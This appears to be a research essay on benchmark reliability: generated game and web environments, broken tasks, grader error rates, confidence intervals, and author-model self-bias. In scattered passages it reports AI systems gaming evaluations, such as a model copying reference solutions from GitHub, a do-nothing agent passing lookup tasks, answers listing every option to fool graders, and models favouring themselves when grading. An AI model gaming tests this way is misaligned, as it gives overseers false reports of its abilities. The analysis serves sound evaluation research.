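Verma and colleagues also ran the whole process with GPT-4o as the author model. Only 10 of its 1,000 games survived. Eight of the ten were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe, and four had "Quantum" in their names. Verma and colleagues take this as early evidence that stronger models write better and harder games.

The filters may explain some of the repetition. The rulebook instructions ruled out games like tic-tac-toe, but the coding instructions used it as their example. GPT-4o may not have followed the first instruction, or it may have written varied rulebooks but successfully programmed only the games that resembled the example. In the second case, letting it run and repair its code could produce a more varied set without a stronger model. The types of the other 990 games would help show which happened, but Verma and colleagues describe only the games that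 passed the filters.

The games by o1 are more varied, but some are close to well-known games. Reach 27 is related to Nim, which the instructions also ruled out. Players add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 27 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 7 and then bringing the total to 17 and 27. The same strategy works in Sequence Duel, where players add a number from 1 to 3. Sequence Duel is one of GPT-4o's two surviving games that don't resemble tic-tac-toe.

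Verma and colleagues used Dolos, a code plagiarism detector, to check the games for copying. The median similarity between each game and its closest match in the collection was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for a sample of plagiarized programs. This is good evidence that o1 didn't keep writing the same code. But two games can have very different code and the same winning strategy, so code similarity is a poor measure of how many different skills a benchmark tests.

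### Adding variety to websites

Generated websites have a similar problem. Kar and colleagues had Claude Code generate thousands of websites for their training system, Weblica, and found that the sites converged on a narrow range of styles and content. To fix this, they randomly assigned each site one of 1,160 subjects, such as aviation or yoga, and one of 961 visual styles. They don't report how similar the sites were before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

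Random subjects and styles also don't guarantee that candidates have to do different things. Sites for a yoga studio and an airline can look different but have the same booking form. Kar and colleagues therefore also assigned each site a skill to test, such as choosing a date or using a map. They got the skills by having GPT-5.2 analyze one model's attempts at tasks from Online-Mind2Web, an existing test, which yielded 19,721 narrow skills in 144 groups. This varies what candidates have to do, but only among skills that the tasks in that one test require.

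### Why more levels don't always mean more evidence

AutoEnv's final set has 358 levels but only 36 environments. The roughly ten levels of each game share its rules, its instructions and any bugs, so a candidate that misunderstands the rules may fail all ten. Statisticians use this formula for grouped data:

effective number of levels = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of levels, m is the number per environment, and ρ measures how similar a candidate's results are across levels of the same environment, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). AutoEnv's 358 levels provide about as much evidence as 65 independent levels if ρ is 0.5, and as much as 36 if ρ is 1.

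The unit that researchers count therefore affects how precise a score seems. In gg-bench, o1 played 3,780 matches, 30 in each of 126 games, and won 36.3%. If the matches were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points. Verma and colleagues report 5.95 points, which is reasonable for a sample of 126 games whose difficulty varies widely. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of only 0.4 to 1.9 points for AutoEnv, but this comes from running the same 36 environments three times, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few environments.

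AutoGym's office tasks are also grouped, though less visibly. Each setting used five workplaces with five fictional employees each, so the 280 tasks in the harder set came from at most 25 employees, about 11 tasks each. If the model that wrote the tasks misunderstood how one of the workplaces operates, the same mistake could affect dozens of tasks.

All the games in gg-bench also share an author model, a set of instructions and a set of filters, and generating more games can't remove the effects of these. Let b be the difference between a candidate's true average on games from this process and its average on the wider range of games that researchers care about. Let σ be how much its win rate varies from game to game, and n the number of games. The typical error is then:

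√(b² + σ²/n)

The published margin for o1 implies that σ is about 34 points. If b were 10 points, the typical error would be 10.4 points with 126 games and 10.0 points with 12,600.

A gg-bench score is therefore evidence about how well a model plays short two-player games that o1 could invent and program correctly, many of them number games. A hundred games written by another model or by human designers would be a better test of whether the result applies to games in general than another thousand from o1.

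## How faulty environments change scores and rankings

Broken tasks and unreliable graders cause errors that affect a whole collection of levels, so adding more levels can't remove them. A simple model shows how much these errors change a score and when they cause the worse candidate to rank first.

### A model of the observed score

Let p be the share of tasks that a candidate would complete if every task worked. Three more numbers describe the test:

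- b is the share of tasks that are broken.
- m is the false-fail rate, the share of correct results that the grader rejects.
- f is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong results that the grader accepts.

A broken task earns nothing. On the other tasks, the candidate passes if it is right and the grader accepts the result, or if it is wrong and the grader misses the mistake. The observed score s is therefore:

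s = (1 − b)[p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 10% of the tasks are broken and both error rates are 5%. Two candidates with true success rates of 95% and 85% will then get:

0.90 × (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) = 81.45%

0.90 × (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05) = 73.35%

Both scores are more than 11 points too low, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 8.1. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

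s₁ − s₂ = (1 − b)(1 − m − f)(p₁ − p₂)

In this example the gap is multiplied by 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. As long as m + f is less than 1, this factor is positive and the better candidate keeps the higher expected score. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models with unreliable rewards, relies on the same condition.

The ranking is correct only on average, because a smaller gap between the candidates is harder to distinguish from chance. If both candidates take the same tasks and their results are otherwise independent, telling them apart with the same confidence takes nearly twice as many tasks as on a faultless test.

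### When errors favor one candidate

The model so far gives both candidates the same error rates. Now suppose that no tasks are broken and the grader never rejects correct work, but it accepts wrong results from one candidate more often than from the other:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 75% |
| Share of its failures that the grader passes | 5% | 40% |
| Points gained from false passes | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 10 |
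| Observed score | 81% | 85% |

B now leads by four points, although A is better by five. With A's false-pass rate at 5%, B would overtake A if B's false-pass rate were above 24%.

A grader that applies the same rule to every candidate can still misjudge some more often than others, because candidates fail in different ways. For example, a grader that searches a reply for the right answer will wrongly pass a candidate that lists every possible answer more often than one that gives a single wrong answer.

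A rule about empty replies had a much larger effect in τ-bench, the customer-service test. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the test into Japanese in *J-tau* and found that the original treated empty replies and badly formed tool calls as technical faults. It retried them up to three times and then left the trial out of the average. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often replied with nothing, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of 11 models. When Yano and colleagues counted such trials as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changed, from 85.3% to 87.3%.

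False fails can be just as uneven. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) studied two agents from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking. HAL had run both on the airline tasks with the same nine models. The Tool-Calling agent was written for τ-bench, and the Generalist was built for many tests. The Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that involve the database.

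τ-bench calculates a score only when a conversation formally ends, and the Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. The grader therefore ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. Liu replayed the Generalist's actions and graded every conversation. Its score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. In the terms of the model, the Generalist had a false-fail rate of about 30% (13 of every 43 successes), while Tool-Calling's was close to zero.

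Most of the recovered passes came from tasks that only require looking something up. τ-bench passes an agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged, a weakness that Zhu and colleagues had exposed with an agent that did nothing. Some of the recovered passes may therefore be undeserved, but the Tool-Calling agent benefited from the same lenient rule. On tasks that require changing the database, the Generalist still rose from 28% to 33%, and it had made the required change itself in every recovered pass. Across 27 runs of the two agents, grading everything reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons between runs, about one in seven.

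Random grader errors seem to do less damage to a ranking. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, used people's judgments to estimate how often its grader was wrong, then simulated 500 noisier versions of the results. GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.2 second in all 500, and only the closely matched models in third to fifth place swapped positions. The simulation treated errors as independent of each other, with rates that depended on the type of criterion and the original verdict, so it couldn't test the effect of a grader that favors one model's style of mistake, which is how B overtook A.

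### The false ceiling

Setting p to 1 in the model gives a perfect candidate's expected score, which acts as a ceiling:

s_max = (1 − b)(1 − m)

With the rates in the first example, this is 85.5%. As candidates approach that ceiling, more of their recorded failures come from the test:

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of recorded failures caused by broken tasks or false fails |
|---|---|---|
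| 30% | 28.8% | 16% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 22% |
| 85% | 73.35% | 52% |
| 95% | 81.45% | 77% |
| 100% | 85.5% | 100% |

The last column counts every broken task as the test's fault, even if the candidate would have failed a working version. At a true rate of 95%, the candidate appears to have 18.55 points left to gain, but only about four come from its own mistakes.

Repairing broken tasks should therefore help strong candidates most. Yano and colleagues repaired six of the airline tasks, for example by adding information that the simulated customer needed. GPT-5.6 Sol then passed 14 of 18 attempts, up from 5, while Qwen3.5-4B passed none, down from 3. The repaired tasks were also in Japanese, but the change of language is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, since its score on the unrepaired airline tasks was lower in Japanese.

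Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, shows the same pattern across more agents. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The fitted relationship was:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

A slope above 1 means that the repairs spread the agents' scores further apart, as the model predicts, though the effect is small here. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, gained over seven points more than the fitted line predicts and rose three places in the ranking. The ranking changed little overall, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the versions (1 would mean identical rankings).

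The simple model probably understates the problem for the strongest candidates, because it keeps the false-fail rate m constant. A better candidate may find correct solutions that the test's author never considered, and a grader built around one solution will reject them. In an early example, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy. The false-fail rate can therefore rise with ability, which lowers the maximum score the strongest candidates can reach.

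An agent can score above the ceiling given by the formula, because it can pass some unfair tasks by luck. For example, some τ-bench tasks didn't specify which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so an agent could pass only by guessing the card in the reference solution.

### One fault in shared code

A typo in one level's instructions affects only that level, while a mistake in the transition rule affects every level of that environment. A mistake in a grader or library can affect every environment that uses it.

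Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found many such faults when they revised SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks, and described them in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. For repositories written in Go, the grader ran every test in the repository instead of only the relevant ones, which caused timeouts and memory failures. Running only the relevant tests changed the grading of 253 tasks. Another part of the grader could start 128 processes to run a small test file and then crash, so they limited the number of processes for 239 tasks.

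A shared fault can also affect some agents more than others. The old grader failed if an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to edit, even when the edit was a normal part of a correct solution. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way. An agent that left those files alone would have avoided the problem without being any better at programming.

In MedAgentBench, which uses simulated medical records, the fault is in the environment's tools. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), a request to change a record returns a success message, but no code changes the record, and the grader relies on that message. An agent that reread the record to check its work would find it unchanged and might waste steps trying to fix it.

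Faults shared by all levels of an environment also make the damage less predictable. If each level in a collection the size of AutoEnv's (36 environments of ten levels each) has a 10% chance of being broken, and levels break independently, the share of broken levels will usually be within about 1.6 percentage points of 10%. If each fault breaks a whole environment, that range widens to about five points, so the same process could produce one collection with 5% of its levels broken and another with 15%.

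Faults in code that several tasks share are easier to find if researchers group failures by that code, because identical errors across otherwise unrelated tasks are unlikely to come from the system being tested.

### How common faults are in published benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that people built, often with several rounds of review. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% for mathematics, 20.6% for agents and tool use, and 42.2% for safety.

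These figures come from a model's findings, some of which are wrong. When people reviewed 56 of the major issues, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If those rates held for all the major issues, the 25.7% would fall to roughly 19 to 23%. The audit also missed 7 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently decided to fix, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 25.7%.

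Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% should not have counted as failures. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a correct result, and in seven the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a computer that had no battery information. The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't be compared directly with a share of tasks. It also depends on which agents the researchers chose, since stronger agents cause fewer of their own failures.

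Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, audited passes as well as failures and found errors in both directions. Experts reviewed 496 results from four families of tool-use tests and disagreed with the grader on 92 of them (18.5%). On one of the tests, which uses a language model as its grader, 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, so a single evaluation of each candidate would be a poor basis for ranking them.

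OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). In one task, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two.

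If b were 0.30 in the model, the highest expected score would be 70%, yet language models had reached 80.3%. OpenAI's definition of "broken" is broader and includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete work passes. Some high scores also came from copying. Dan and colleagues describe a language model that copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With access to GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them.

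Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the set. Not all of these tasks were necessarily broken. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, and another 15 changes fixed no defect. The reviewers also rejected many reported faults, leaving 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last audit unchanged at that stage.

Researchers who start from the same test can end up keeping different tasks, depending on what they count as faulty. HAL's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version that keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Yano and colleagues started from a later revision, repaired six tasks, and kept 41 others unchanged apart from the translation.

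### Why review missed them

People who check the parts of a task separately miss many faults. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and computer setup. They found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review, and its creators confirmed all 12. One task's instructions named a different data file from the one the solution used. Another task asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader looked for their ordinary names.

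Tu and colleagues suggest that task authors become attached to their own solutions and forget to state choices that seem obvious to them. COBA, the auditing method in *AgentSuite* (2026), also looks for mismatches between the request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules, using both fixed checks and reviews by language models. Its findings closely matched those of expert reviewers, and the flawed tasks it found could change the results of model comparisons.

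### What the audits imply for generated environments

None of these percentages can be used as an estimate of b for a generated test, because the audits cover different kinds of task, count different things and mostly examine finished benchmarks. Unchecked generated websites can be much worse, as the 500 sites showed, but a generated test that has passed strict checks could be better than a handwritten one.

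Some generated tasks are guaranteed to be solvable, unlike hand-written ones. Yano and colleagues didn't check τ-bench's telecom tasks for solvability because the program that assembles them ensures that each has a solution. But solvable tasks can still be scored wrongly. Liu found that a fault in the code for rescoring old runs lowered some telecom scores by as much as 82 points.

The audits give good reason to doubt that a round of human review makes a test reliable. Generated environments have the same connected parts, so an author model can also write instructions that conflict with its grader. These environments may have fewer chances to improve after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks within months of its release. A private test that its developers regenerate every month would have few outside users and little time for anyone to notice a problem.

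Developers can replace a doubtful generated task with little effort, whereas a hand-written one may have taken people days. Discarding tasks is safe only if developers also track which ones they remove, since dropping every task that candidates fail would raise scores even if all the tasks worked. For the same reason, the gains that Wang and colleagues report after removing flagged tasks, 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, don't by themselves prove that those tasks were faulty.

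### Finding out why a candidate failed

A report can make faults visible by separating the reasons for failure. Dong and colleagues sorted each recorded failure into one of four groups: a real failure by the agent, a false fail, a broken task, or a case with too little evidence to decide. Two language models from different companies judged every run independently. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The researchers analyzed the agent's mistakes only after this review, classifying each real failure by the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

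This requires accurate records. τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and Liu found the grader's actions mixed into 68% of 2,334 saved airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the full reference solution. Labeling each action with who took it would prevent this confusion. Liu also recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored, since readers who saw "51% graded" beside the Generalist's score would have known not to trust the comparison.

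People should check a sample of passes as well as failures, and do so for each candidate. If a is the share of checked passes that are wrong and c is the share of checked failures that are wrong, a corrected score on working tasks is:

p̂ = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)c

In the earlier example, all the grader's mistakes were false passes, so checking failures would reveal none of them. But if people checked 50 passes from each candidate, they would expect to find about six false passes for B and fewer than one for A. With enough checks, B's corrected score would approach 0.85 × (1 − 0.118) = 75%.

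*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends reporting false passes and false fails separately, because a combined accuracy figure can hide whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Suppose one grader's only error is rejecting 10% of correct work, and another's is accepting 10% of wrong work. Both shrink the gap between candidates' scores to 90% of its true size, but a candidate with a true success rate of 20% scores 18% with the first grader and 28% with the second.

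### Repairing and rescoring

A test needs a new version number whenever a repair changes its instructions, environment code, starting states or grader, since any of these changes can affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues released their repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, lists results from version 2.0 separately from older ones.

Repairs need their own checks because, as Buchanan and colleagues found, some proposed fixes only hid the symptom, for example by making a grader accept more answers. When a task's instructions left out something that the hidden tests required, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions. They never changed a hidden test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the new text, and the researchers kept the repair only if that solution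 passed. In the final set, every reference solution passes and every empty submission fails.

If researchers fix only the grader, they can use it to rescore saved runs. If they change the instructions or environment, they have to run the agents again, because the agents might have acted differently. For example, one SWE-bench Pro task asked for the names of installed applications. The hidden test expected "Sample", but the old instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app", and none passed. After the instructions were revised to require removing ".app", all five agents tested on the new version solved the task.

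Even rescoring saved runs can go wrong. Liu describes three cases from τ²-bench:

| What changed | Effect on old results | Warning to users |
|---|---|---|
| The grading code for banking tasks | Reversed 4 of 136 pairwise comparisons and moved one model from ninth to a tie for fifth | The developers announced that scores weren't comparable |
| The criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks | Changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, in both directions, and reversed two models | The developers listed the changes but gave no warning about comparisons |
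| The replay of telecom runs, which left out the customer's tools for one type of agent | Lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points | The program warned about individual calls but still produced a score |

The banking change was a correct repair, so a reordered ranking doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. The telecom scores were wrong because the program replayed the runs in an incomplete environment. A safer program would first use the old grader to reproduce the old scores, then stop if too many tool responses differ from the saved ones. Deterministic environments make this easier, because any difference must come from a change in the code or the setup. Developers should also publish the old and new verdicts for each task, so readers can see which repairs changed a score.

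### Intervals based on environments

The interval around a score should also treat levels that share rules and code as a group. One way to do this is to calculate the difference between two candidates within each environment, then measure how much those differences vary:

d̄ ± t · s_d / √E

Here d̄ is the average difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, E is the number of environments, and t is about 2 for a 95% interval.

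Suppose one candidate scores 82% and another 75% on 36 environments with ten levels each. Treating all 360 levels as independent gives an interval of about 1 to 13 points for the difference, so the first candidate seems better. But if the difference varies between environments with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval is about −1.5 to 15.5, and the second candidate could be just as good.

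Researchers can do the same for a whole ranking with a bootstrap. They draw 36 environments at random, allowing repeats, and keep all ten levels of each. They then recalculate the ranking and repeat the process thousands of times. If a candidate comes first in only 60% of the draws, its lead is weak. Buchanan and colleagues resampled individual Terminal-Bench tasks this way, which is reasonable because each task has its own instructions, setup and tests. They found an interval of 0.881 to 0.979 for the rank correlation between the two versions of the benchmark.

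The right unit to resample when computing a confidence interval for a generated test is the largest group of levels likely to share a fault, which may be a family of environments built from one template. If all 36 environments use the same faulty grader, every resample contains the fault, so the confidence interval can be narrow and still miss the true score.

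## When the model that wrote the test also takes it

A narrow interval can also hide an error that affects only one candidate. If o1 writes 126 games and then plays them alongside other models, its score may include an author advantage, meaning extra points that come from having written the test rather than from ability.

### How an author model could gain

A candidate has no memory of writing a game, so any advantage has to come from habits that the model has both as an author and as a player. A model may follow a rulebook more easily when it is written in the model's own style. It may also fill gaps in the rules the same way in both roles. If the rulebook for Number Duel didn't mention ties, o1's program would still need a rule for them, and o1 might guess that rule more often than other models would. Finally, a model that is good at Nim may write many games related to Nim and then play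 them well.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured similar effects on test questions with checkable answers. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote tests of math and language understanding and took one another's tests. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models:

self-bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test)

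The average self-bias was 0.103 in math and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scores 50%, a self-bias of 0.103 is worth about five points. The researchers then measured possible causes one at a time:

| Possible cause | What the model did | Self-bias in math | Self-bias in language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Rephrased human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Familiar subjects | Wrote questions, which o3-mini then reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
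| Its own wrong answers | Wrote the answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The causes overlap, so the rows add up to more than the total. The answer key is by far the largest cause. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test, and the grader then marks the wrong answer correct. In a game, code works out the winner, so this cause matters only where the code contains one of the author's mistakes. Wording and subject matter together come to about 0.045 in math, or roughly two points on a test where the average score is 50%.

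### Tests built from one model's failures

A model can also be at a disadvantage if developers choose tasks because that model fails them. Suppose models A and B both complete 60% of a set of office tasks, half scheduling and half spreadsheets. A completes 80% of the scheduling tasks and 40% of the spreadsheet tasks, and B does the reverse. A new test based on A's failures would consist mostly of spreadsheet tasks, and B would look far better than A.

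AutoGym can target a model's failures, which suits its main purpose, training. It runs the target model several times and calculates the model's success rate for each skill. If the rate is below 30%, the next round of tasks puts less weight on that skill, and if it is above 80%, the tasks get harder. In the example about late deliveries, agents had used the 85% standard instead of the correct 90% and had read only the first page of results, so AutoGym made both traps more common.

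Noronha and colleagues built the 92 tasks about dates and schedules this way, from the failures of gpt-oss-120b. Of these tasks, 58.7% were easy for that model, compared with 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. This gap of about 30 points doesn't show an effect of targeting, because the gap was 29 points on the easier set of office tasks and 38 on the harder set, neither of which targeted gpt-oss-120b. A weaker model would do worse on all three sets regardless of targeting.

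Another weakness of the comparison is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks. If models have an advantage on tests written by models from their own family, that advantage would also widen the gap. A better comparison would use a third model, from neither family, that is about as capable as gpt-oss-120b. If the third model did much better on the tasks about dates, targeting would be the likely reason.

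Using one model's results to set a test's overall difficulty seems less risky than building the test around that model's weaknesses. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a system that used feedback from o4-mini to generate versions of τ-bench at chosen levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed comparably on them, which suggests the tests had not become specific to o4-mini.

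### A translation experiment that separates writing from grading

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied models that write a test, take it and grade it. They used translation because an independent program, MetricX-QE, can score a translation without a reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish), and all three translated every text into English. The researchers avoided languages such as Chinese because all the models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves little room for bias to appear.

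They converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated:

bias of model i = θ(i, i) − average of θ(i, o) over the other models o

Here θ(i, o) is the average rank of model i on the test that model o wrote and graded. A negative bias means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it. For example, Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's. The last two average 1.67, so Claude's bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

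| The model's role | Who wrote the texts | What scored the translations | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | The model | MetricX-QE | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the test | People | The model | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | The model | The model | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models both wrote and graded the tests, each came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two tests. Writing the test produced a smaller bias than grading it, but some bias remained even when MetricX-QE was the grader.

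Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, because doing both produced more bias than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT, grading human-written texts produced even more bias than doing both. The texts were different, so the results can't simply be added or subtracted.

The writing bias likely arose because the models wrote repetitively in languages they knew poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara broke down into repetition, and one repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini was slightly better than the others at removing this repetition in translation. The repetition survived in 81% of Gemini's translations of its own faulty Bemba texts, compared with 87% for GPT and 95% for Claude.

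Texts were easier to translate when the model that wrote them also wrote a reference translation for each one. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the average error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. But the models still favored themselves when they wrote only the texts. In generated environments, a model that writes a reference solution with each task may similarly avoid tasks that it can't solve.

More varied texts reduced the bias. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers chose the 50 that resembled one another most and the 50 that resembled one another least:

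| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most similar texts | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Writing only, most varied texts | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Writing and grading, most similar texts | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

Variety removed Claude's writing bias but only part of Gemini's and GPT's. When the models also graded, variety cut Gemini's bias by more than a third, Claude's by only about an eighth, and GPT's hardly at all.

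### Whether this applies to games scored by code

The effect is probably smaller in games. Code determines the winner, which removes the grading bias. Author models also write rulebooks in English, a language they handle very well. When the models in the translation experiment wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara, the writing bias was close to zero (0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT and −0.08 for Claude).

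But a model that writes fluent English can still produce games with little variety. Eight of GPT-4o's ten surviving games were nearly tic-tac-toe, and the same kind of repetition seems to have caused the bias in translation. Xu and colleagues also had models write open-ended questions for chatbots and grade the answers. GPT's bias was about −0.2 whether the questions were in English, Korean or Bemba, so the rarity of a language can't fully explain the bias, at least for this model. A direct test on games would be more convincing than either argument.

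### What the scores on gg-bench and AutoEnv show

o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took the tests they had written:

| gg-bench | Matches won (95% interval) | AutoEnv | Share of estimated maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1 (author)** | 36.3% (± 6.0) | o3 | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% (± 5.1) | GPT-5 | 46.8% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% (± 5.7) | **Claude Sonnet 4 (author)** | 40.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% (± 3.1) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% |
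| GPT-4o | 8.9% (± 2.8) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% (± 2.3) | Kimi K2 | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% (± 2.8) | GPT-4o-mini | 12.0% |

o1 came first on its own test, but its interval overlaps those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. All the models played the same games, so comparing them game by game would give a more precise answer than these separate intervals. Even a certain lead wouldn't prove that o1 had an author advantage, because it might simply be the best player.

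Claude's third place is equally inconclusive. It finished only 1.3 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an author advantage of two points would have been enough to lift it from fourth to third. Claude scored slightly lower than Gemini on the 28 ordinary environments (38.1% compared with 39.0%), but came third overall because it scored higher on the eight environments with reversed meanings (49.5% compared with 41.0%).

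Claude may have done better on these eight environments because it was good at guessing which meanings Claude would reverse. But Kimi K2, which wrote none of the environments, also did much better on these eight than on the rest (40.7% compared with 28.9%). Zhang and colleagues would need environments that Claude didn't write to tell whether its authorship affected its result.

These scores date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all the ones in the table. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play 50 strategy games against other models, and GPT-6 Astra ranks first. But the published results list the games by complexity, not by author, so they can't be used to measure author advantage either.

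### Every author's tests, taken by every candidate

The solution is a crossed design, in which several models write tests and every candidate takes all of them. The authors should get the same instructions, and their tests should go through the same filters, none of which should depend on the candidates' scores. A simple model of the results is:

score of candidate i on author j's tests = average + ability of i + easiness of j's tests + author advantage (only if i = j)

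Suppose models A and B each write a set of games and play both sets:

| | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's games | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| B's games | 52 | 58 | −6 |

If the author advantage is the same size for both models, it adds to A's lead on A's games and reduces it on B's games:

true lead + advantage = 10

true lead − advantage = −6

The author advantage is therefore 8 points, and A's adjusted lead is 2. A would have led B by 10 points on a test with only A's games and trailed by 6 on a test with only B's games.

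Scores from two models are not enough to check the assumption that both have the same advantage. A third candidate, C, that wrote neither set can help. If C gets the same score on both sets, they are equally difficult, and each author's advantage is 8 points. But if C scores 45 on A's games and 49 on B's, A's games are 4 points harder. A's advantage is then 12 points, B's is 4, and B is really the better player by 2 points. In practice there should be several outsiders, since any one might happen to be better suited to one author's games.

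Precise estimates also require enough games. Suppose each author writes 36 games and the difference between A's and B's scores varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 25 points. The advantage of 8 and the lead of 2 then each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the experiment would show that authors have an advantage but not which model is better.

In a crossed version of gg-bench with four authors, every candidate would have to play four times as many matches as in the original. Weaker authors would also need many more attempts to produce enough usable games. At GPT-4o's pass rate, producing 126 would take about 12,600 attempts.

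*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) shows how to analyze results of this kind. One model writes out a tree-structured expression as text and another tries to recover it, with 16 models in both roles. The study fits this formula:

log( P(correct) / (1 − P(correct)) ) = μ + θ_i + β_j − δ_k

Here θ_i is the reader's skill, β_j is the writer's clarity, and δ_k is the expression's difficulty. Writers' clarity varied about twice as much as readers' skill, with standard deviations of 1.93 and 0.98. The formula has no term for a model reading its own text, but adding one would give an estimate of author advantage.

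### Crossed results for exam questions

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design for exam questions, most of them multiple choice. In the largest comparison, eight models from different families wrote computer science questions and 12 models answered them. Some families did better on their own questions, GPT models most of all (+2.6 points), while others did worse, including Qwen (−3.1) and Claude (−9.1).

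Part of this is due to difficulty, since Claude and Qwen wrote the questions that were hardest for the candidates as a whole. After a rough correction that subtracts the difference in difficulty, seven of the eight gaps lie between −1.2 and +1.1 points, and Claude's is about −6. Claude's figure comes from a single model answering 243 of its own questions, so it is weak evidence that writing a test puts a model at a disadvantage. The other seven families show no sign of a large author advantage.

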